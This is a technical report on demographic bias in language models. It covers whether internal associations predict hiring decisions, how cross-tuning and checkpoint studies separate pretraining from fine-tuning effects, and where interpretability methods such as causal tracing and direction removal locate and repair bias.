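Like bias transfer, the link seems weaker after fine-tuning than when users only prompt the model, according to the summary of earlier research in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025). Better measures may help, such as the metric in *RPAM* (2026). It detected every human-like association its developers tested in three models, and they present it as highly predictive of a model's outputs. But a metric that matches human word associations may still not predict decisions such as who gets an interview.

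*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* provides the strongest recent evidence against relying on associations. It asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, to estimate how likely people with various Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. Seven of the eight gave clearly higher estimates for surnames associated with the elite than for common ones, by as much as 62 percentage points in Gemini 3.6 Flash.

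The models then scored identical applications under different surnames for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. In five models, including Gemini, any advantage for elite surnames was smaller than 0.10 standard deviations. Results for the other three were less certain, but none showed a consistent advantage. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was only 0.20. With so few models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so this one alone doesn't rule out a relationship. The small effects on decisions are more convincing. They may be small because each application included four kinds of relevant evidence that the models could use instead of the surname.

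An internal difference that has no measurable effect on a model's outputs in one test might affect them under other conditions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* measured how strongly three models represented applicants for an IT job as experts, using 111 résumés with different names. The internal scores differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. When the researchers directly changed Gemma-2-2B's internal states, pushing them towards "expert" raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them towards "novice" lowered it to 25%.

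So the representation can affect hiring, but the differences between groups may have been too small to do so. The direction of any effect is also hard to predict. In Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

A cut-off can hide such a difference. Suppose equally qualified applicants from groups A and B receive internal scores of 4 and 3, and the model accepts anyone who scores above zero, so everyone passes. If the employer rewrites the prompt to be more selective and this lowers every score by 3.5, group A passes with 0.5 and group B fails with −0.5, although the difference between their scores is still one point. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of the résumés in the experiment, which left little room for a gap in acceptance rates. Adding realistic details to a hiring prompt can similarly expose a bias that a simpler prompt did not.

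Disparate-impact law concerns outcomes, so an association that changes no decision would not support a claim. Bai and colleagues add that a model with no such associations might not be desirable, because it could be unable to recognise stereotypes.

An internal test is most useful for deciding what an outcome audit should include. Before adding the new question, the employer in the dialect example could have compared the screener's internal responses to pairs of answers with and without the marker. A large difference would have justified a matched-application test, which could have revealed the pass rates of 50% and 10% before the screener disadvantaged any applicants. After a repair, the employer could run the internal test again to check whether the association was gone.

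An internal test that finds no bias would not excuse a low impact ratio, because biased hiring records or a badly chosen cut-off could still cause the disparity. The test also covers only the associations that someone thought to look for.

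## How can pretraining be told apart from fine-tuning as the source of a bias?

The most reliable method is cross-tuning, in which researchers fine-tune each of two pretrained models on each of two datasets, repeat every combination with several random seeds, and check whether the bias changes with the pretrained model or with the fine-tuning data. Comparisons that take less compute rule out fewer explanations. So far, experiments on general-purpose language models mostly point to pretraining, while experiments on classifiers trained for a single task have pointed to the fine-tuning data.

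### Measuring one model at successive stages

The simplest comparison measures a model before and after later training. Yahia and colleagues did this with more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from two open families of language models, Olmo 2 and Pythia. One of their main benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, contains 1,677 pairs of sentences such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. The Olmo 2 model with one billion weights scored as follows:

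| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 38.4% |
| 10,000 steps (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 46.3% |
| 130,000 steps (7% of pretraining) | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 50.9% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 53.2% |
| End of midtraining | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| End of post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

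Nearly 90% of the rise in the overall score during pretraining came in the first 130,000 steps. The overall score did not change in the later stages, although post-training lowered the score for race by 3.7 points and raised the score for nationality by 4.6.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. An untrained model has learned no stereotypes, so it should score about 50%, but this one gave the better score to the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion. The adjustment for length is a likely reason. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so the sentence with more letters per token gets the better score, regardless of content. The religion score rose by more than 20 points during pretraining, to 43%, although 43% on its own would look like a slight preference against stereotypes.

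Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The smaller models chose some answer letters much more often than others, which can push the bias score towards zero even when a model is biased. The sentence scores avoid that problem but do not test the model's decisions. The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the largest current systems.

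The researchers conclude that removing bias effectively requires changes to pretraining. Their results don't establish this, because they studied only ordinary post-training, and training aimed at particular stereotypes might remove more bias.

By a different measure, post-training had a large effect. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to write 9,600 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts did not state the worker's gender, so the researchers used a classifier to identify the gender the model had chosen. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after training on example answers, 2.8 times after preference tuning and 3.1 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If half the base model's workers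 had been women, the final increase would bring the share to about 76%. However, the differences between occupations persisted.

These results are compatible with the flat overall scores in Olmo 2. If post-training makes a model more likely to use "she" for workers in every occupation, its choices become more stereotyped for nurses and less stereotyped for surgeons. The score on a benchmark that counts stereotyped choices might therefore hardly change.

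Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the three later checkpoints followed an instruction. Those three received the same instructions, and the odds still rose by about a third from the first to the last. Gadhia and colleagues could not explain the shift by counting words in the example answers, where words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7% and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Comparing stages can show that one of them changed a bias without showing what in that stage caused the change.

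### Training the same task from scratch

In a from-scratch control, the researcher trains a randomly initialized network of the same design on only the fine-tuning data and checks it for the same bias. If the bias appears, the fine-tuning data were enough to produce it without pretraining.

Steed and colleagues used this control in the study that found fine-tuning data mattered more, averaging the results over ten runs. Across occupations, the gender gaps without pretraining correlated at 0.93 with the gaps in the pretrained network. Across identity terms in the toxicity task, the correlation was 0.64, which leaves more room for an effect of pretraining. But accuracy in that task fell from 94.3% to 67.4% without pretraining, and a system that makes so many more errors may distribute them differently across identity terms for reasons unrelated to inherited bias.

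Training a control model from random weights wouldn't help an employer with only a few thousand job applications, because the model couldn't learn language from so little text.

### Swapping the pretrained model

A more practical test is to swap the pretrained model while keeping the fine-tuning data and settings the same. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model is a language model adapted to give answers a numerical score. Developers use the scores in post-training to teach other models which answers people prefer, so a bias in a reward model can spread to those models.

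The researchers began with ten published reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each reward model ranked possible answers. Some answers, such as "success", concerned agency (individual goals), while others, such as "love", concerned communion (relationships with other people).

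Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Both families favoured communion words in their ten highest-scoring answers, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly, with an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

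These ten models differed in size and in their developers' methods as well as in origin. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based models had more than eight billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. They found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns, both in the instruction-trained versions and in the versions with only pretraining.

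To compare every possible one-token answer, they used a result from the mathematics of preference tuning. Suppose a developer tunes model 1 to earn a high reward, r, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the resulting model 2 gives answer y to prompt x with probability:

P₂(y|x) = P₁(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

Here β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

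r(x, y) = (1/β) × log[P₂(y|x) ÷ P₁(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

The log ratio between two models therefore acts like the reward that would turn one into the other, even if nobody trained either from the other. But raw log ratios exaggerate rare tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a trillion in one model and one in 100 million in the other, the ratio is 10,000, although neither model would ever produce the token. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, p and q:

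score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.60. The score is 0.325 × 2.48, or about 0.81, while the rare token scores less than a ten-millionth.

In the comparison between the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers tested.

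Finally, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Using a second source of data, they tested amounts from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs and found that it took roughly 100,000 to reduce the gap. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between published Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities.

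The controlled runs are strong evidence that the starting model matters. They are weaker evidence that pretraining does, because each run started from an instruction-trained model, so swapping models also changed the earlier post-training. Only the comparison of 82 nouns includes the pretrained versions. The researchers also fixed the random seed, so the runs do not show how much the gap varies by chance.

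A reward model's preference for "freedom" over "love" could matter in hiring, because recommendation letters tend to describe women in more communal and less agentic terms than men, as Christian and colleagues note. But the preference is not itself discrimination, and they did not test whether the reward models treat men and women differently.

### Crossing models with datasets

Changing only the pretrained model cannot show whether changing the data would have mattered more. Suppose a team fine-tunes models A and B on two sets of hiring records and measures the gap between men's and women's selection rates, in percentage points:

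| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | |

model effect = 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 points

data effect = 5 − 4 = 1 point

Replacing model A would reduce the gap far more than replacing dataset 1. In this example, changing the dataset makes the same one-point difference with either model. But suppose model A had gaps of 8 and 1 on the two datasets, and model B had gaps of 1 and 8. Both effects would then average zero, even though the gap would depend heavily on which model was paired with which dataset, which statisticians call an interaction.

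Chance affects every number in the table, which is why the team needs several seeds. If it trains each combination k times, and the results within a combination have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of either effect is:

standard error = s ÷ √k

With three seeds and a standard deviation of two points, the standard error is about 1.2 points and the 95% margin of error is about 2.7. The model effect of 6 points is clearly more than chance, but the data effect of 1 point could easily be zero. If the standard deviation were six points, the margin would be about eight, and even the model effect could be chance. A team that ran each combination only once could not tell these two cases apart.

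The result also depends on which models and datasets the team chooses. If both datasets came from the same managers' records, the data effect would be small, however much those managers discriminated. The table therefore shows which of the available replacements would reduce the bias more, but it does not measure how much of the bias pretraining caused.

*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* gives a real example of an interaction. The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model, mBERT, and a Bengali one, BanglaBERT, on each of 19 sentiment datasets, then tested the 38 resulting systems on sentences expressing different identities.

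With mBERT, four datasets produced a consistent lean towards sentences about women and 13 towards sentences about men, so the data clearly mattered. But two of those four datasets produced a lean towards men in BanglaBERT. Another dataset produced the same lean in both models, towards Indian over Bangladeshi identity. The researchers checked each system on ten subsets of the test sentences but report no repeated training runs, so some of the reversals might disappear with another seed.

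### Cross-tuning with 32 biases

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* introduced the term cross-tuning. The researchers used two language models, Olmo 7B and T5 11B, and the instruction dataset originally paired with each, Tulu-2 for Olmo and Flan for T5. They trained all four combinations of model and dataset, repeating each with three random seeds.

Most of the 32 biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* are cognitive. The few social ones include stereotyping and favouring one's own group. One of the cognitive biases is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In the anchoring test, a model gives the share of a budget it would allocate, then answers again after the prompt mentions a figure such as 74%. The difference between the two answers is converted to a score from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model showed the expected bias.

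Olmo and T5 suited the experiment because their original instruction training had moved some biases in opposite directions. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, Olmo's score had gone from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. In the experiment, most of the Olmo-based models still had negative scores, and most of the T5-based models still had positive ones. If the instruction data had caused this difference, swapping the datasets should have swapped the directions.

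To compare all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. They then checked whether points lay closer together when the models shared a pretrained model or when they shared instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which they averaged over all the points:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is a point's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from the points in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

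| Models grouped by | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked best, matching the silhouette score of an algorithm that could choose its own two groups. But the groups overlapped a great deal, and models built on different pretrained models were only about 12% further apart than models built on the same one. When the researchers used the separate scores for 200 scenarios per bias, grouping by instruction data also did better than chance, with a silhouette score of 0.034, compared with 0.066 for grouping by pretrained model. These figures support the claim that the pretrained model mattered more, but they give weaker support to the paper's conclusion that instruction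 training made only minor adjustments.

Some biases also varied with the seed, from close to zero with one to much larger with another. Even after averaging over three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the developers' own instruction-trained versions at only 0.49 for Olmo and 0.59 for T5.

Some of that mismatch may come from how the researchers saved compute in training. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and so might exaggerate the pretrained model's influence. They checked their result on six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that outside developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or another dataset, ShareGPT. These also grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by fine-tuning dataset. The researchers did not control how those developers trained the models, but the agreement makes it less likely that LoRA alone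 explains the main result.

Olmo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the effect of the pretrained model may not come entirely from its data. Anchoring may also have different origins from a preference for male surgeons. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about gaps between men and women or between racial groups.

### How much depends on a single pretraining run?

Cross-tuning experiments usually repeat the fine-tuning but not the pretraining, which costs far more. In the invented table, model A might have the larger gap because of its data and design, or because of chance in its single pretraining run.

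Yahia and colleagues were able to measure that kind of chance for a small model, Pythia 410M, because its developers and other researchers had pretrained it ten times on the same data with different random seeds. All ten runs followed a similar course, with scores rising early and then levelling off, but they ended in different places:

| CrowS-Pairs category | Number of pairs | Lowest score | Highest score | Range in points |
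|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,677 | 48.8% | 52.8% | 3.9 |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9% | 61.3% | 4.4 |
| Race | 508 | 45.3% | 52.0% | 6.7 |
| Disability | 65 | 64.6% | 76.9% | 12.3 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.4 |

The range for physical appearance is wide partly because the category has so few pairs that a difference of 14 accounts for the whole range. Still, someone comparing two pretrained models on this benchmark could mistake chance for a real difference. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by ten points on physical appearance, but the seed would be an unlikely explanation for a ten-point difference on gender, at least in a model like this one.

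Choosing the random seed with the best bias score does not reliably fix the bias. The run that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, the study's other main benchmark.

### Why do the studies point in different directions?

The studies that point to pretraining differ from Steed and colleagues' work in what the later training covered and in what the researchers measured:

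| Study | Training after pretraining | What the researchers measured | Stronger influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | Over 320,000 biographies, or about 100,000 comments, labelled for one task | Unequal error rates on the same task | Fine-tuning data |
| *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* | About 350,000 instructions on many subjects | 32 mostly cognitive biases | Pretrained model |
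| Christian and colleagues | 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs | Rankings of words about values | Starting model, but less with more data |
| Yahia and colleagues | General midtraining and post-training | Probabilities of stereotyped sentences | Pretraining |

The first difference probably matters most. Steed and colleagues trained the network three times on a set of biographies, every one of which was an example of the decision they later measured. The network learned from surgeons' biographies which words go with surgeons, including words that also indicate gender. The later training in the other three studies covered many subjects, and probably few of the examples concerned the tested behaviour. The experiments by Salman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning tends not to change a bias that its examples don't involve.

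The amount of relevant training also seems to matter. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models became more alike as Christian and colleagues added preference data, much as extra pictures removed an inherited gender bias from Wang and Russakovsky's image networks. The Qwen results show that no fixed amount always works.

Some of the disagreement could also come from the choice of measure. A model's decisions can change during training even if the probabilities it assigns to sentences stay stable. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's hiring tests, instruction training increased the effects of race, gender and disability.

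A from-scratch control shows whether the fine-tuning data are enough to produce a gap, while cross-tuning shows whether changing the model or the data affects the finished system more. The data could be enough to produce a gap in a screener, and a different pretrained model could still make that gap much smaller.

The hypothetical résumé screener falls between the two groups of studies. Its fine-tuning examples concern exactly the decision at issue, as in Steed and colleagues' work, but an employer usually has far fewer examples than they had, so more of the pretrained model's behaviour may remain.

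The employer could test this with a small crossed experiment. It would fine-tune each of two open-weight models separately on its original records and on a version with corrected decisions, using three seeds per combination, for 12 runs in total. It would compare the resulting models' selection rates on the same held-out set of applications. LoRA would reduce the computing required, but the result might not hold for a screener trained in another way.

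## Where inside the model does an inherited bias sit?

An inherited bias seems to be spread across more than one part of a model. In small language models, researchers have traced stereotypes to the internal states at the word that names a group, and states from before and after post-training were almost interchangeable. In larger models, removing the directions that encode race and gender greatly reduced a bias in hiring decisions. But where a model carries a bias can be a poor guide to where to repair it.

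A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the next layer updates. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and feed-forward blocks transform each token's state separately. A neuron is a single number in these calculations. An association between "nurse" and "she" could depend on any of these parts.

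### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a protected attribute, such as sex or race, from a model's internal states. The researcher runs labelled examples through the model, saves the states at one layer and trains the probe on them without changing the model's weights. If the probe predicts the attribute better than chance on new examples, the states contain information about it.

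The accuracy of always guessing the most common answer depends on the attribute. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), a study of image models that users can direct with text, trained probes on 30,000 photographs of faces. Such guessing would have been right 52.9% of the time for gender but only 19.0% for race, which had seven categories. The probes could still recover demographic information after the text had directed the model away from a person.

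Finding an attribute in a model's internal state doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose a screener's last internal state for one applicant is (4, 1), where the first number stands for relevant experience and the second for sex, coded 1 or −1. A probe can predict every applicant's sex from the second number. But if the score is twice the first number plus zero times the second, changing the 1 to −1 leaves the score at 8.

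In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) studied GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza trained a probe to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites, then identified the neurons that contributed most to the probe's accuracy. Setting those neurons to zero hardly changed the models' tendency to produce stereotypes. *Bias A-head?* (2025), as summarised by D'Souza, instead chose attention heads by their contribution to a stereotype score. Masking those heads reduced the measured bias with little loss of performance.

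### Changing one component at a time

Establishing that a component affects the output requires changing it and measuring the result. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were the first to study gender bias this way, mainly in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

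They then measured how much of this effect passes through each neuron or attention head. They left "nurse" in the prompt but set one component to the value it would have if the prompt contained "man". For example, if this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the component's indirect effect would be 1, about a hundredth of the total effect.

Vig and colleagues found that relatively few components accounted for much of the effect, and that some amplified one another. However, the effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" partly reflects the fact that "he" refers to men. So a component with a large indirect effect may encode grammar the model needs as well as a stereotype.

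### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing disrupts the input with noise instead of replacing a word. Yahia and colleagues, who also measured bias across hundreds of training checkpoints, applied it to pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The method compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researchers feed in both sentences and save the internal state of every token at every layer. They also record the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, as a length-adjusted difference in log probability.
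2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy" at the input. The model loses much of the information about which country the sentence concerns, and the preference usually shrinks.
3. In the restored run, they use the same noise but put back one clean state, for one token at one layer. The later layers then continue their calculations from there.

The normalised indirect effect is the share of the lost preference that the restored state brings back:

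normalised indirect effect = (restored preference − corrupted preference) ÷ (clean preference − corrupted preference)

Suppose the preference is 0.24 in the clean run, 0.14 in the corrupted run and 0.21 in the restored run. Restoring this one state recovers 0.07 of the 0.10 that the noise removed, so the effect is 0.7. Repeating the calculation for every token and layer maps where the model carries the association.

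These numbers are close to the real averages for gender stereotypes in Olmo 2 1B. The noise removed about 40% of that model's preference, and the map covers only that part. The rest may be unrelated to the group, because some words are more probable than others in almost any sentence. For race in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the noise removed about 85%, so the map covers more of the preference.

### Tracing a bias through post-training

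Yahia and colleagues traced gender, race and profession stereotypes in three model families, before and after post-training. This table gives the normalised indirect effects for gender at the group word. The first column of results shows the effect of restoring the word's whole state after the first layer. The other two show the effect of restoring only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs in the first three or four layers.

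| Model | Version | Whole state | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | Before post-training | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Olmo 2 1B | After | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Before | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | After | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Before | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | After | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The high values for the whole state are expected, since the noise entered at that word. Restoring the attention outputs recovered most of the preference in Qwen2.5 and almost none in Llama 3.2, so findings about where bias sits in one model family may not apply to another. Within each family, post-training changed the values very little. The largest difference between the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model was 0.17, across all three types of stereotype and all positions compared.

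The researchers then gave the post-trained model a noisy input and restored a state saved from the pretrained model. They also did the reverse. At the group word in the first layer, a state from the other model worked about as well as the model's own. The effects differed by at most 0.024, and none of the 18 differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Interchangeable states are evidence of inheritance because a state's effect depends on the layers that process it. If post-training had erased the pretrained association and then taught the model the same stereotype again, the two versions might give identical answers. But the later version could well represent the stereotype with different numbers, and a state from the earlier version would then recover little of the bias. If the earlier state still works, the later version has probably kept the association in its original form.

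The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because post-training had hardly changed these models. The median similarity between versions' weights was 0.987 for Llama 3.2, 0.995 for Olmo 2 and 0.9999 for Qwen2.5, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction. States from such similar models would probably be interchangeable for almost any behaviour. A screener that an employer has fine-tuned heavily on its own records could give a different result.

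The comparison also needs to use the checkpoint that the fine-tuned model started from. The weights of the published base version of Olmo 2 1B have almost no similarity to those of the instruction-trained version, which came from a different checkpoint. An auditor who compared the two could wrongly conclude that post-training had changed the whole network.

Post-training can also change what a model does with the information it keeps. Wang and colleagues measured how much a candidate's stated group pushed Olmo 3 32B towards or away from hiring at each layer, before and after instruction training. Training made almost no difference in the early layers, but by the final layer it had shifted the model towards hiring women (+0.267) and Black candidates (+0.440), and slightly away from hiring disabled candidates (−0.083). This would be consistent with the tracing results if early layers keep the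 pretrained association and later layers change how it affects decisions. But the two studies used different models and measures, so this is only a possibility.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

A researcher can also test whether a model uses an attribute by removing that attribute from the model's internal states. Karvonen and Marks did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), with models that screened real IT résumés under different names. The four open-weight models they tested had race gaps of less than two percentage points when given simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate.

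The gaps grew when the prompt included details about the employer, such as its name, locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's description left the gaps in those three models about as large. Asking them to reason first removed the race gap, but it came back when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the written explanations the researchers checked mentioned race or gender.

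To remove race, they first found its direction. They took the average state for prompts about Black people and the average for prompts about White people, then subtracted one from the other, with an adjustment for how much each number normally varies. They did the same for gender. If u is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, each state v becomes:

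v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose White names average 3 along the race direction u and Black names average 1, so b is the midpoint, 2. The edit sets every applicant's value along u to 2, whether it started at 3.4 or 0.8. Setting the value to zero instead, as older methods for word vectors did, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks made this change at every token and layer. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. They had derived the directions from a separate set of artificial prompts, not from the résumés. The change also reduced a gap between anonymous résumés that listed a historically Black college and those that listed a mostly White one. This makes it more likely that the models had been responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

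Changing the states changed the decisions, which is stronger evidence than a probe can give. But it doesn't show where the bias came from, because all the models had already gone through instruction training. To link the bias to pretraining, a researcher could take the directions from the pretrained version of a model and check whether they work equally well in the instruction-trained version.

Simpler repairs had mixed results in two 2026 studies. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés, and all five favoured women. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the advantage. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests after a privacy filter had processed the résumés. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* reports that removing race and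 gender directions from image models' representation of the user's text did not fix the bias, perhaps because the image still supplied the information.

### What removal does to accuracy and related attributes

Karvonen and Marks checked for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also recorded how many candidates each model accepted when the prompt included details about the employer:

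| Model | MMLU score before | After | Acceptance rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The repair reduced accuracy only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B. That model's acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain this whole increase. Even if the model had begun with 12-point gaps for both race and gender, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would have added only about 12 points. An employer would therefore need to reset its cut-off after the repair and check whether the screener still picked good candidates.

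Removing one attribute can also affect others. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) studied this in Gemma-2 9B with sparse autoencoders. These extra networks rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise. The researchers asked the model to match professions with races, genders and levels of education, then switched off selected features and measured how far its answers were from a reference distribution.

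Switching off features that had contributed to a model's guesses of people's race from their names reduced its racial stereotyping of professions by 34.2% and its accuracy at identifying race from names by 2.1%. The equivalent change for gender reduced stereotyping by only 6.1%, with no loss of accuracy. The figure for race is an average across professions, and answers became more balanced for engineers but less balanced for janitors and carpenters.

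For education, the same method increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "bachelor's degree" for almost every profession. When features were chosen by their correlation with education instead, education bias fell by about 31%, but race bias rose by 3%. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as a known problem that reducing one bias can amplify another.

What the features respond to may explain some of these side effects. Many of the features Shan and Mueller switched off responded to formal or technical language, not to explicit mentions of a group. In a résumé screener, such features could also carry information about an applicant's skills.

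Sparse autoencoders don't always find a feature to remove. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. The model's internal states differed between the names, but none of the features that differed most had a recognisable connection to race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoder may have had too few features to isolate it.

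### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Another approach uses a crosscoder, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes as learning one dictionary of features from the states of a base model and its fine-tuned version together. Each feature has a separate direction in each model. If the directions for a women's colleges feature had a length of 1.0 in the base model and 0.9 in the fine-tuned model, both would contain the feature, which would suggest inheritance. If the lengths were 0 and 0.9, fine-tuning would seem to have added it.

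A crosscoder can lead an auditor to blame the wrong training stage for a bias. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* warns that a crosscoder may label a feature as new when the base model represents the same concept through a combination of other features. An auditor could then blame fine-tuning for a bias that came from pretraining. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that the standard training method favours shared features over those that only one model has, which could lead an auditor to blame pretraining for a bias that the employer's data introduced.

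*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tuning on a narrow task, which is closer to how the résumé screener was trained. It also cites a growing body of research in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted mechanisms the model already had. That makes inheritance plausible in general, but fine-tuning could still introduce a new bias into an existing mechanism. Researchers have used crosscoders mainly to study instruction training, chat behaviour and rare behaviours, so using them to trace a demographic bias is largely untested.

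### Is the located site the best place to edit?

Repairing a bias where tracing finds it assumes that edits work better there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts, such as the country a city is in, through GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They then tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing different layers, and checked whether the edits worked better where tracing had found the fact.

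Tracing results alone explained only 1.6% of the variation in editing success. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Some layers were better to edit than others, but where the model stored the particular fact hardly mattered.

Part of the reason may be that there was little variation for tracing to explain, since the editing method's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing facts and strengthening them. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation in success, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

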